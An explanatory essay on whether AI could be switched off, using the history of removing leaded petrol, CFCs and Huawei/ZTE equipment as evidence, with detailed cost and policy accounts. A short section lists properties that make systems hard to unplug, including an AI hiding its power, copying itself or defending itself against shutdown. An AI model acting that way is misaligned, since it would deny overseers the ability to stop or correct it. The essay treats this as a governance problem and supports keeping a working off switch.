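# What forced removal of embedded technologies teaches about switching off AI

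## What an AI off switch would have to do

An AI off switch is the set of technical, legal and institutional means by which a society could stop the development or use of artificial intelligence on demand. People often ask why a dangerous AI couldn't just be unplugged, and one program on one known machine can be. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI failures might spread, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that disconnecting a model, revoking its permissions or shutting down its hardware works in many settings. They have doubts about cases where people and other machines have already acted on the model's output, or where essential services have come to depend on it.

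Whether an AI system can be switched off depends on whether anyone is technically able to stop it, who has the authority to give the order, and whether the people who rely on it can bear the loss. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee the others. A hospital might hold the contract, the passwords and the legal right to switch off the software that schedules its operations, and still leave it on because no one on the staff can draw up the schedule without it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same predicament in general terms, with an organisation that keeps its formal authority and physical access but finds them harder and harder to use because it lacks a workable alternative.

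The history of removing other technologies is evidence about how people cope with losing them. Governments have ordered lead out of petrol, phased out CFCs (the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators and spray cans) and made phone companies remove equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Before 1 January 2000, organisations across the world had to repair software that stored the year as two digits. All these things were embedded, meaning that other products, procedures and skills had grown up around them, so removing them meant changing much else. A removal is forced when a law, treaty or official order requires it and users would otherwise have carried on. This history offers little evidence about an AI that resists shutdown, because lead additives and telephone exchanges did nothing to prevent their own removal.

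### The switch and the halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the infrastructure that would let the world carry out a Halt, their term for "a global moratorium on the development and deployment of frontier AI systems" (the most capable ones). The Halt would last until researchers had good reason to think work could resume without risking catastrophe, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and expect the present course of AI development to end in catastrophe, quite possibly human extinction.

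Readers don't have to share that expectation to follow the distinction between the switch, which is a capacity, and the Halt, which is one use of it. Governments could build the switch without committing to use it, and Barnett and Scher's main request is only that humanity preserve the option. They say a stop could be short or long, and could cover the training of new models, the use of existing ones, or both. They sketch three stages: an emergency response to an acute danger, a pause of months to years to buy time, and then a moratorium of years or longer.

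They name the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as candidates to give the order, but don't choose among them. Their research questions include whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do it, and with what legal powers, and how to balance the risk of false alarms against the risk of late ones. In response to the worry that an authoritarian government might capture such a switch, they propose early agreement on a multilateral treaty with the same obligations for every party. That may reduce the danger of capture, but someone could still give the order by mistake, and the harm would depend on how much people had come to rely on AI by then.

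On the technical side, Barnett and Scher focus mainly on controlling chips. Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, large collections of them can be detected, and few companies are in their supply chain. Barnett and Scher concede that controlling chips may become less effective, because better algorithms could reduce the number needed for dangerous work and more countries could learn to make their own.

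*Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban on advanced AI research could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone, and that most people would notice only that ChatGPT changed less often. This would require regulators to verify that nobody was using the permitted chips for forbidden work. The worse their means of verification, the more services they would have to close. A government that judged a system already in service to be the danger would still have to take away something people use.

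### What makes a system hard to unplug

Several properties can make a system hard to shut down, and a system need not have all of them. Some systems gain power too quickly for anyone to react, as a flood does. Some show no visible sign of their power or of the harm they will do until late. This problem is acute with AI because researchers cannot yet reliably determine a neural network's aims from its inner workings. Some systems are robust. Engineers try to remove any single point of failure so that a service survives a power cut, and the spare capacity they add also makes a deliberate shutdown harder. Some systems can defend themselves, as a large company does with lawyers and public relations, or an army with weapons. Some expand, and software can be copied at almost no cost, either by the program itself or by its users.

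The remaining property is dependence, which, unlike the others, requires no fault or hostility in the system. A large bank, a power station or a telephone network becomes hard to close because other valuable things depend on it. The collateral damage makes closure less attractive to whoever is considering it, even where the case for closure is sound. It also gives the people who would lose a livelihood or a convenience a reason to oppose the order. People who talk about what "we" should unplug overlook these differing interests. A regulator, a software supplier and a clinic that uses the product are unlikely to agree on how much risk justifies how much disruption, especially when the evidence of risk is ambiguous.

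Commercial incentives push the same way. A developer competing for customers has good reason to make its product robust and hard to do without, but at best mixed reasons to make one that hides its effects or copies itself. Dependence may therefore come first, and by design. It can be emotional as well as economic. Users who regard a chatbot as a friend or partner may resist losing it as strongly as a firm would resist losing its payroll system. Dependence can also deepen after the purchase, as staff lose the skill to do the work unaided.

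Sienicki and Sienicki break the capacity to intervene into six factors:

- the ability to locate the harmful process
- the visibility of its behaviour
- the availability of someone with effective authority
- the ability to isolate or interrupt the parts involved
- the dependence of important functions on the system
- the availability of independent fallback, a temporary way to keep the service going

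The proposed function has six variables but no specific form or weights, and it is not intended as an index. It is useful as a checklist because it shows how much of the problem a physical switch doesn't address. Location, visibility and isolation affect whether anyone can stop the system, authority concerns who may do so, and dependence and fallback determine what is lost. The factors also interfere with one another. Spare capacity keeps a hospital running during a shutdown if it is independent of the failed system, but if it consists of more copies of the same model, the hospital has more things to switch off.

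### Four scopes of removal

How much people lose depends heavily on what the order covers. The narrowest order removes one model, meaning one trained AI program. Its users can often switch to another model, perhaps from the same provider, but they have to retest whatever they had tuned to the old one.

An order against one vendor reaches further because it covers all of the company's products, including any hidden inside other firms' products, which users have to find before they can replace them. Substitutes, meaning permanent replacements that do the same job, have to come from competitors, if there are any. The orders against Huawei and ZTE were of this kind.

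A government may instead forbid one kind of use, such as deciding asylum claims with AI. The ban would cover competitors' models too, so the task would go back to people or older software, or go undone. The rules on leaded petrol were more like this than like a ban on one vendor, because they applied to every refiner and the industry needed a different way of making fuel.

The widest scope is AI in general. This is close to the most extensive form of Barnett and Scher's Halt, which includes existing systems, and is far broader than any of the older cases. Lead, CFCs and network equipment each did a small number of identifiable jobs. A general ban on AI would disrupt software development, translation, customer service and medical paperwork in the same week, and the affected organisations would all be looking for substitutes at once.

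A shutdown order may cover more copies of a model than it can reach in practice. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider or a contractor controls, so the operator can cut off access centrally. Anyone can download, copy and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an order to the developer doesn't remove existing copies.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the standard explanation of why societies let themselves become dependent on things they may later want to remove. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

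Collingridge's own example was the motor car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts that people in 1908 could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Their descendants know these harms well but find the car very hard to change because of entrenchment, in which technologies grow to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many.

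Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he focused on making late correction easier. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo at little expense, and to keep several technical options open. He also identified features that make a technology inflexible. Genus and Stirling list these as long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and reliance on specialised infrastructure. In his account, competition can add to the inflexibility, because rival firms or nations race to perfect the same design and stop exploring others.

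Croy saw a problem with this advice. Flexibility costs money, and someone has to decide how much of it to buy. But if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it or the losses from failing to, so nobody could set a sensible budget for correction. Croy's answer was that foresight is a matter of degree, since most technologies are neither wholly mysterious nor fully understood. While knowledge is thin, developers should make sure that at least some of the alternatives they pursue are easy to reverse. This weaker advice seems right for AI, whose effects are already easier to foresee than air pollution was in 1908. Its users can name many of the tasks that would stop without it, even if they cannot name all the harms.

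The dilemma is also less absolute than usually stated. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares it with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the tension is real but can often be overcome. Advocates of control tend to lose at first, then gain ground as the harm grows with the scale of use and engineers show that remedies work at moderate cost. Regulators, for example, let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up.

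Two qualifications in the article matter for AI. Catching up late counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Most of the successes also involved harms that spread in familiar physical ways, such as a known pollutant from a known source. Technologies that are diffuse, loosely defined capabilities have been harder to control, and that is a fair description of a general-purpose AI model.

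### Five questions for each case

"Costly and slow" is not a measurement. To learn how costly and how slow, one has to look at particular removals and ask the same things of each:

1. What prompted the removal? Proven harm, a suspected security risk and a fixed date on the calendar give people different amounts of time and different reasons to cooperate.
2. How did those responsible find the dependencies? Some had a dependency map, a record of where the technology was in use and what would fail without it. Others had to draw one up under pressure.
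3. What replaced the technology? A substitute may have existed beforehand, or users may have got by on a fallback or on exemptions, which are permissions to go on using the banned thing where no substitute is ready.
4. How did the time and the cost compare with the plan?
5. What remained in use after the main removal was over, whether by exemption, by oversight or illegally?

The evidence from past removals is skewed because most of the well-known ones succeeded. A completed phase-out leaves behind a treaty body or an agency that publishes figures, while an abandoned one leaves scattered complaints. There may be no record at all of removals that officials considered but rejected as too expensive, and those cases would be the best evidence of how high the costs can go.

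Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, as evidence that states can act together against a dangerous technology, but they caution that such precedents often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits. AI is likely to be extremely useful to economies and armies well before anyone would need to stop it. This difference suggests that the historical record understates the losses a broad removal of AI would cause. It does not settle how long removal would take, because a provider can withdraw a hosted model far faster than a phone company can replace its radio masts, and users may then have no time to prepare.

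## Leaded petrol, and the aircraft that still use it

Oil refiners began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in the 1920s, mainly to stop engines knocking. Knock happens when part of the compressed fuel and air in a cylinder explodes before the flame from the spark reaches it, which wastes power and can wreck the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock. Engines that compress the mixture harder get more work out of each gallon but need fuel with a higher octane rating, and adding a few grams of lead per gallon was the cheapest way to raise it. The lead also left a thin protective deposit on the valve seats, the metal rings that the exhaust valves close against. Without it, soft seats could wear away under heavy loads, a fault called valve-seat recession.

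Carmakers who wanted to do without lead had to fit harder valve seats and, at first, build engines with lower compression. Refiners had to replace the octane that lead had supplied. They could put more of the fuel through reforming or isomerisation units, which rearrange its molecules into shapes that resist knock, or blend in other additives such as alcohols. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), an analysis for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), found that each option cost more than lead at the margin. So substitutes existed, and the dispute was largely about who would pay for them and how soon.

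### The American phase-down

EPA first restricted lead in petrol in 1973, partly for health reasons and partly to protect catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to fit to most new cars to meet limits on exhaust pollution. Lead ruins a converter by coating its catalyst. EPA therefore required larger filling stations to stock an unleaded grade from July 1974, in time for the 1975 models. It also limited the average lead content of all the petrol a refinery made, leaded and unleaded, with looser interim limits for small refiners. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the limits in 1976.

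Nobody had to scrap or convert an old car. Drivers of older cars kept buying leaded petrol, and EPA expected demand to shrink as those cars wore out. Removing a technology through normal turnover is cheap because owners replace equipment when they would have anyway. It is also slow, and it depends on new equipment not using the old supply. An organisation that plans to drop an AI model as each contract comes up for renewal is relying on the same process.

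The averaging rule let refineries put more lead in each leaded gallon as turnover reduced leaded petrol's share of their output. Under a limit of half a gram per gallon, a refinery whose output was half leaded could put one gram in each leaded gallon, and once the leaded share had fallen to a quarter it could put in two. In 1982 EPA closed this gap by applying the limit to leaded petrol alone, at 1.10 grams per leaded gallon, and predicted a steady fall in total lead.

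The fall was slower than EPA had predicted, chiefly because of misfuelling, the use of leaded petrol in cars built for unleaded. An EPA survey in 1983 found misfuelling in about 15.5 per cent of those cars, up from 13.5 per cent the year before. Schwartz and colleagues thought the true rate was probably higher, because owners could decline to have their cars tested. Leaded petrol was cheaper at the pump, and the price gap was three or four times the difference in production cost. Misfuelling damaged catalytic converters, and in cars with the newer type this raised hydrocarbon emissions by 500 per cent and carbon monoxide by 300 per cent. Federal law forbade filling stations to misfuel cars but did not apply to drivers, and inspectors could not watch all of the more than 100,000 retail outlets and some 100 million cars that needed unleaded. Annual inspections in the areas that lacked them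 would have cost about $650 million a year, more than removing nearly all the lead from the fuel. Schwartz and colleagues expected leaded petrol to level off at no less than a fifth of all sales if EPA did nothing further.

In March 1985 EPA cut the lead limit to 0.50 grams per leaded gallon from 1 July and 0.10 grams from 1 January 1986. At 0.10 grams, leaded regular would cost more to make than unleaded regular, because refiners sold leaded at a higher octane and would have to reach that octane by other means. EPA expected leaded's price advantage to shrink or reverse, and most misfuelling to stop without more inspectors.

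EPA still allowed a tenth of a gram of lead per gallon of petrol, to protect the valve seats in older engines. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a fact sheet from the US Congress's auditors, reports that EPA had concluded from three vehicle studies that engines designed for leaded petrol needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per gallon. The allowance was in effect an exemption, like the one the ozone treaty later made for CFCs in asthma inhalers, but the need for it was already in doubt. Engines without hardened valve seats had worn badly at sustained high speed on test tracks, but seldom in ordinary use. The US Army had switched trucks, construction machines and generators to unleaded in the mid-1970s without detecting extra valve trouble, and the Postal Service had done the same with its heavy trucks in 1980.

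The EPA considered a complete ban that would take effect as early as 1988. Congress wrote one into the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, and it took effect for road vehicles on 1 January 1996. By then leaded petrol made up less than one per cent of sales. The ban did not cover aircraft, racing cars, farm machinery or boats.

### Trading and banking lead rights

Some refineries could replace lead far more cheaply than others. From 1982 the EPA let them average across companies, so that one could put 1.20 grams of lead in a gallon if another put in 1.00. In 1985 it added banking, which let a refinery that went below the limit that year save its unused rights for 1986 or 1987, or sell them.

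An invented example shows where the saving comes from. Refineries A and B each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in the second half of 1985, and both have used 1.10 grams of lead per gallon. The new limit of 0.50 grams per gallon gives each the right to use 50 million grams, so each must remove 60 million. A has spare reforming capacity and can replace the lost octane for 1 cent per gram of lead removed. B is an older plant and pays 4 cents per gram.

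| | A removes | B removes | A pays | B pays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trading | 60m grams | 60m grams | $0.6m | $2.4m | $3.0m |
| B buys 20m rights from A at 2.5 cents | 80m grams | 40m grams | $0.8m less $0.5m received = $0.3m | $1.6m plus $0.5m paid = $2.1m | $2.4m |

The two refineries still use 100 million grams between them, and each is $300,000 better off. Both would gain at any price between 1 and 4 cents.

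In 1986 the limit drops to 0.10 grams, and the last grams are the hardest to replace. If replacing them costs B 6 cents each, while A can remove another 10 million grams in 1985 for 2 cents each, A can do that, bank the rights and sell them to B. A then spends an extra $200,000 and B avoids spending $600,000, so together they save a further $400,000. Total lead over the two years is unchanged, but more of the reduction comes in the first year.

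Before the programme began, Schwartz and colleagues estimated that banking would save about $200 million between 1985 and 1987. In *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, Newell and Rogers (2003) later estimated that trading and banking together had saved hundreds of millions of dollars, with only a modest loss to transaction costs. They also found that banking made the phase-down faster.

Trading also reduced political opposition. Small refiners were natural opponents because many could not afford new plant, but they could now buy rights from competitors with octane to spare. *Leading the Charge*, a business history of the programme, treats this political effect as more important than the efficiency gain, because it built agreement on a strict rule under an administration that had promised to deregulate industry. Refiners that had already invested in unleaded capacity also had reason to accept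 the rule, because they cared more about competing on equal terms than about deregulation.

### What it cost, and who invested

To estimate the cost, Schwartz and colleagues used a computer model of the American refining industry that calculated the cheapest way to make a given set of products under a given lead limit. They ran it at 1.10 grams and at the tighter limits, and took the difference in cost. The model was in effect a map of the industry's dependencies, and EPA used it to check, before issuing the order, that existing equipment could meet demand. Supply looked doubtful only during the summer peak under very unlikely combinations of bad conditions.

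The extra refining would cost $608 million in 1986, in 1983 dollars, and less each year after that as demand for leaded petrol declined. Against this they set about $1.9 billion of benefits for 1986:

- $914 million in car maintenance, because lead corroded exhausts and fouled spark plugs and oil
- $600 million in children's health and schooling
- $222 million from lower emissions of other pollutants
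- $187 million in fuel economy

EPA based its figure for children on an estimate that the rule would keep some 172,000 of them below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which federal health officials advised follow-up. Each child above that level would need on average $900 of medical care and $2,600 of extra teaching. The figure leaves out any lasting damage, and any benefit to children who were already below the threshold. EPA estimated a further $5.9 billion in benefits from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, mostly through fewer deaths, but did not rely on this estimate because the studies behind it were so new. The rule's benefits easily exceeded its costs without it. Maintenance savings alone exceeded the refining cost, so motorists as a group had been paying more to use lead than refiners saved by adding it.

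These were forecasts of averages, and some people would lose out. *Effects on minority and low-income households of the EPA proposal*, a study from Argonne National Laboratory, found that among car-owning households, those with low incomes and those of Hispanic and some other minority groups had a disproportionate share of the vehicles that needed leaded petrol, so their costs would be comparatively high. Phasing out a technology as old equipment is replaced tends to have this effect, because poorer people keep old equipment longest.

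Kerr and Newell (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, followed American refineries from 1971 to 1995 and estimated how the chance that a plant would install isomerisation equipment varied with the rules in force and the plant's characteristics. Tighter limits led to more investment. Refineries with low costs, which expected to sell rights, were more likely to invest than those with high costs, which expected to buy them, and this gap was wider under trading than under limits that each plant had to meet alone.

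### From the UN partnership to Algeria

In 2002 almost all low- and middle-income countries still sold leaded petrol. That year governments, oil and car companies and campaign groups formed the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles at the UN summit in Johannesburg, with the UN Environment Programme as its host. Sub-Saharan Africa was the first of the partnership's regions to phase out leaded petrol, at the start of 2006. Many African countries imported refined petrol, so they could switch by changing their orders, without having to rebuild a refinery as other countries did. They also benefited from switching late, because carmakers and refiners elsewhere had already developed and tested what they needed.

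The countries that kept using leaded petrol longest tended to have old state refineries, conflict or both. Bribery also played a part. Innospec, the last large maker of tetraethyl lead, pleaded guilty in American and British courts in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria's filling stations stopped selling leaded petrol in July 2021. The following month, the UN announced that its use in cars had ended worldwide, 47 years after American stations were first required to stock unleaded.

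### Why aircraft still need lead

Leaded petrol is now used mainly in small aircraft with piston engines. They burn 100LL (100 octane, low lead), whose lead content is low only compared with older aviation fuels. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (July 2026) counts about 175,000 active aircraft that used some 180 million gallons in 2023. That is just over a thousandth of what American road vehicles burn, so refiners have little reason to develop a new fuel for these aircraft.

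Many of these aircraft could use lower-octane fuel. Unleaded fuels of 91 or 94 octane suit most low-performance engines, and some can run on car petrol without ethanol. Large engines with high compression or turbochargers need higher octane to prevent knock, because they hold high power for minutes during take-off and climb and rely mainly on air for cooling. Severe knock can destroy such an engine in flight. Aircraft with these engines are a minority of the fleet but burn a large part of the fuel, and an airport with only one tank will stock the grade that every aircraft can use.

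Waiting for old aircraft to be retired helps little, because owners keep piston aircraft flying for forty or fifty years. An aircraft's certificate specifies its fuel, so changing fuel will require at least a new placard by the filler cap, a supplement to the pilot's handbook and a logbook entry, usually from a certified mechanic, for every aircraft. Some will also need different ignition timing, new pistons or replacement parts in the fuel system.

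The industry looked for a drop-in fuel that would need none of this, and one research programme evaluated 279 experimental blends. The FAA has now concluded that a drop-in replacement is not feasible, in part because the specification for 100LL includes lead. In 2024 Congress told the agency to help eliminate leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, and by the end of 2032 in Alaska, where small aircraft provide transport that nothing else can and bulk fuel typically arrives once a year. The same law stops airports that take federal money from withdrawing 100LL before then, unless a replacement meets set criteria. This protects pilots from being stranded, but it also prevents an airport with a single tank from switching early.

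### Three fuels and an argument

Three companies or partnerships have a 100-octane unleaded fuel. In 2022, the FAA approved G100UL, from the Oklahoma firm GAMI, for every spark-ignition piston engine and nearly every aeroplane in its database. Swift Fuels' 100R has a narrower approval, which the agency extended in July 2026 to more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas*). It had yet to be tested in higher-compression engines. UL100, from LyondellBasell and VP Racing, is in a government test programme and may be authorised in spring 2027.

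Four airports sold the unleaded fuel G100UL in the summer of 2026. In *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2*, a post on a pilot's blog, Papaefstathiou (2026) takes this as evidence that the obstacle is institutional and has little to do with chemistry, because regulators, manufacturers and associations have each looked after their own short-term interests. Papaefstathiou burns leaded fuel in an engine designed for car petrol, and therefore changes the oil twice as often. In *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), Earthjustice's environmental lawyers and allied groups also point out that nearly all piston aircraft already have an approved alternative to leaded fuel.

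The people who would have to sell or vouch for the fuel have reasons to hesitate. GAMI's approval covers the engine and the aircraft, but not whether the fuel suits the tanks, hoses and lorries that deliver it. GAMI also uses its own specification, while its two rivals have gone through an industry standards body whose review distributors and insurers trust. In June 2024 the aircraft maker Cirrus warned that G100UL could degrade the sealant in its fuel tanks. That December a Californian mechanic reported that the fuel damaged paint in some circumstances and made new nitrile O-rings swell beyond their limits after soaking for five or six days. GAMI recommends seals made of other materials. The FAA considers the causes of the damage hard to isolate, because how a surface was prepared may matter as much as the fuel.

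Valve-seat recession has also come up again. In 2023 the University of North Dakota reported it in engines running on 94-octane unleaded fuel, and the engine maker Lycoming found that the fuel might contribute under certain conditions. The critics have a strong case about lower-performance aircraft, many of which could have stopped using leaded fuel years ago. For the rest, approval of unleaded fuel has not settled whether it will damage old aircraft over years of use.

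Each of the three fuels can be mixed with 100LL in an aircraft's tank, or its maker is seeking approval for that, but no maker supports mixing its fuel with a rival's. If airports choose different fuels, a pilot could land with one on board and find only another for sale. The FAA intends to let the market decide which fuel prevails, and is testing mixtures of them to see how much trouble mixing could cause.

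### Late 2026

About 3,200 American airports sell leaded aviation petrol (100LL), and 212 sell unleaded. Offering both does not do much by itself to displace leaded fuel. Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport in San Diego stocks an unleaded alternative, yet *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years, the most of any airport in the country.

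The 2030 target stands, though *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA's deputy administrator called the schedule aggressive in July. The agency expects to finish comparing the fuels in spring 2027 and publish a fuller plan late that year. A period of market experience would then run to the middle or end of 2028, leaving about two years for the national changeover. New production can take more than two years to bring on line, and the supply chain holds 9 to 18 months' worth of 100LL. The FAA has not yet proposed the regulation that would end sales, although a 2023 EPA finding that aircraft lead endangers health obliges the FAA to write one. *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* (Ryan, 2026) faults the plan for not defining how widely available unleaded fuel must be before 100LL can be withdrawn. California has passed its own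 ban, which takes effect in January 2031.

Supplies of tetraethyl lead could end before the fleet is ready for unleaded fuel. The American market depends on a single supplier, which has indicated that it will eventually stop making the additive, and the other possible sources include China. If supplies ended that early, owners would face the same bills for approvals and alterations, and aircraft with no other usable fuel would be grounded in the meantime.

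## CFCs and the treaty that removed them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Unlike lead, which did one job in one product, they did half a dozen jobs in industries that otherwise had little in common. They don't burn, hardly react with anything and are only mildly toxic. From the 1930s manufacturers used them in refrigerators in place of ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which had poisoned people. CFCs later went into spray cans, plastic foam, asthma inhalers and the baths that cleaned circuit boards.

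Their stability also made them harmful. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks a CFC molecule down, so it drifts up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off its chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Little else happened until 1985, when British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

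Two families of related chemicals replaced CFCs in many uses. HCFCs contain hydrogen, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. HFCs contain no chlorine. Neither was a simple replacement, because each use had its own equipment and rules.

| Use | Main CFCs | Replacements | What else had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators | CFC-12 | HFC-134a, isobutane | Compressors and oil; fire precautions for isobutane |
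| Car air conditioning | CFC-12 | HFC-134a | Oil, seals and service fittings |
| Insulating foam | CFC-11 | HCFC-141b, pentane | Foam recipes; ventilation and fire safety for pentane |
| Spray cans | CFC-11, CFC-12 | Hydrocarbon gases, pumps | Fire protection in filling plants |
| Circuit-board cleaning | CFC-113 | Water, citrus-based solvents, flux that needs no cleaning | Soldering methods and customers' specifications |
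| Asthma inhalers | CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-114 | HFC propellants, dry powder | Valves, drug formulas, clinical trials and approvals |

A spray-can factory could switch away from CFCs in months, while an inhaler company needed years of trials. An order to stop using a general-purpose AI model would likewise be easy for some users to follow and hard for others.

### How the treaty worked

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty controlled the supply of ozone-depleting chemicals and left each country to decide which users should give them up first. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by its ozone depletion potential, which is the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11.

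Suppose a country consumed 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 (weight 1.0) and 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8). A 50 per cent cut would reduce its total from 1,800 weighted tonnes to 900. It could halve its use of both chemicals, or it could drop CFC-113 and keep 900 tonnes of CFC-12. Users who could switch cheaply thus gave the others more time, much as refineries with spare octane did for their competitors under the lead credits.

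The 1987 text required industrial countries to freeze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by 50 per cent from mid-1998. In London in 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1 January 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per head had a later timetable that ended on 1 January 2010.

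The parties could tighten the schedule this quickly because the treaty let them change the limits on chemicals it already listed by a vote that bound every member. Only adding new chemicals required another ratification. Industry had also changed its position. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists linked CFCs to ozone loss, and within days DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making them. DuPont expected to sell the replacements, so it would benefit from a firm deadline.

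The parties relied on technical panels to find out how much further they could go. The treaty requires them to review its controls at least every four years using scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence, and many of the people who supplied the technical evidence worked for companies that used CFCs. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the treaty, Parson gives these panels much of the credit for its speed. Engineers joined partly to learn how other firms were solving the same problem, and as they compared solutions they kept finding that bigger cuts were feasible. Many of their employers had a stake in the panels' conclusions, but a refrigeration engineer who called a change impossible had to say so in front of others who had already made it.

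The treaty's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. From 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting CFCs to them. The ban later extended to goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would lose most of its suppliers and customers as membership grew. Every state eventually joined, and the treaty now has 198 parties.

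Despite the penalty, China and India held out until the London meeting agreed to pay for poorer countries' conversion. The Multilateral Fund covers incremental cost, such as the extra expense of making a refrigerator without CFCs. An executive committee with equal numbers of rich and developing countries approves the projects. Three UN agencies, the World Bank or individual donor governments carry them out, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. By the early 2020s the fund had committed some $4 billion, part of it for closing factories, including about $150 million for China's CFC producers and $82 million for India's. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, though $335 million of that is unspent money from earlier years.

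The $4 billion is a small sum for a programme that has run for more than three decades in well over a hundred countries. It excludes everything that firms and consumers in rich countries paid for their own phase-out, so it is not the full cost.

### The solvent written into military contracts

Electronics makers used CFC-113 to wash circuit boards after soldering. Flux, which cleans the metal so that solder will stick, leaves residues that can later corrode a board or cause short circuits. CFC-113 removed these residues without harming plastics or workers. *Cleaning and Cleanliness Test Program Phase 1 Test Results* (1989), a report from IPC, the circuit-board industry's trade association, calls CFC-113 and its blends the industry's "solvent of choice" for their stability and low toxicity.

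Many manufacturers could not have stopped using CFC-113 even if they had found something better. US military specifications set which flux contractors had to use and which solvents could remove it, and in practice those solvents were blends of CFC-113. Companies that built both military and civilian equipment often used the same process for both, and foreign forces and civilian buyers copied the American wording. A common estimate attributed about half the electronics industry's use of CFC-113 to these specifications. An inventory of factories and tanks would not have shown this dependency, because it was written into contracts.

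In 1988 Stephen Andersen, an EPA official, set up a working group to deal with the specification. The standards library GlobalSpec lists the group's members as the Defense Department, military contractors, commercial manufacturers, suppliers of materials and equipment, the trade association and the EPA. The group therefore included the people who wrote the specification, those who had to comply with it and those who hoped to sell an alternative.

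The group first measured how clean CFC-113 left a standard soldered test board and made that result the benchmark. An electronics productivity centre and the Naval Avionics Center ran the tests, and the first results appeared in October 1989. Anyone with another cleaner could then put it through the same procedure, and if it left boards at least as clean, the military had grounds to accept it. This performance standard replaced a rule that had named a product.

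The approach opened the market to very different methods. AT&T backed a solvent made from citrus peel. Other firms washed boards in water, or changed the flux so that it left a harmless residue and the boards didn't need cleaning. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, changed its flux and by its own account spent about $1 million on the switch and saved about $4 million on solvent and waste disposal.

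A board that was clean on the day of the test might still fail years later, and some users with more at stake tested for longer. *LLNL and TRW extend benchmark environmental stress testing*, a report from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, describes trials that compared two alternative cleaners with a standard CFC cleaner. The trials followed the group's seven-day programme of environmental stress and electrical measurement, with small changes, but ran for 28 days.

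Specifications for aircraft, ships and weapons, as well as electronics, called for CFCs. In 1992 Congress passed a law that, from June 1993, barred new defence contracts from requiring the most damaging ozone-depleting chemicals unless a senior official certified that no suitable substitute existed. The armed services then had to review their specifications and justify each remaining use. A company that wants to know whether it could drop an AI supplier can similarly check whether its contracts and procedures name a particular model when the task only needs a certain accuracy.

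### Predicted and actual costs

People often cite the phase-out as proof that industry exaggerates the cost of regulation. James Hammitt, an economist who had worked on early forecasts of the cost of limiting CFCs, checked this claim in *Are the Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (2000). He compared published predictions of the marginal cost, which is the cost of eliminating the last tonne a given limit required, with later evidence from the market.

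His method assumes that a business short of CFCs will either pay more for them or switch. If the price has risen by $5 a kilogram, users who could switch for less than that will have done so, and switching would cost the remaining buyers more. The price increase therefore indicates the cost of the last reductions, without any business having to disclose what it spent on a new production line.

On this measure, forecasters had overestimated the cost for CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were used in cooling and foam, but not for CFC-113. Northern Telecom saved money by switching from CFC-113, and many other firms could too, but the marginal cost reflects the most reluctant users. Some precision cleaning was hard to change, so a few firms kept the price high.

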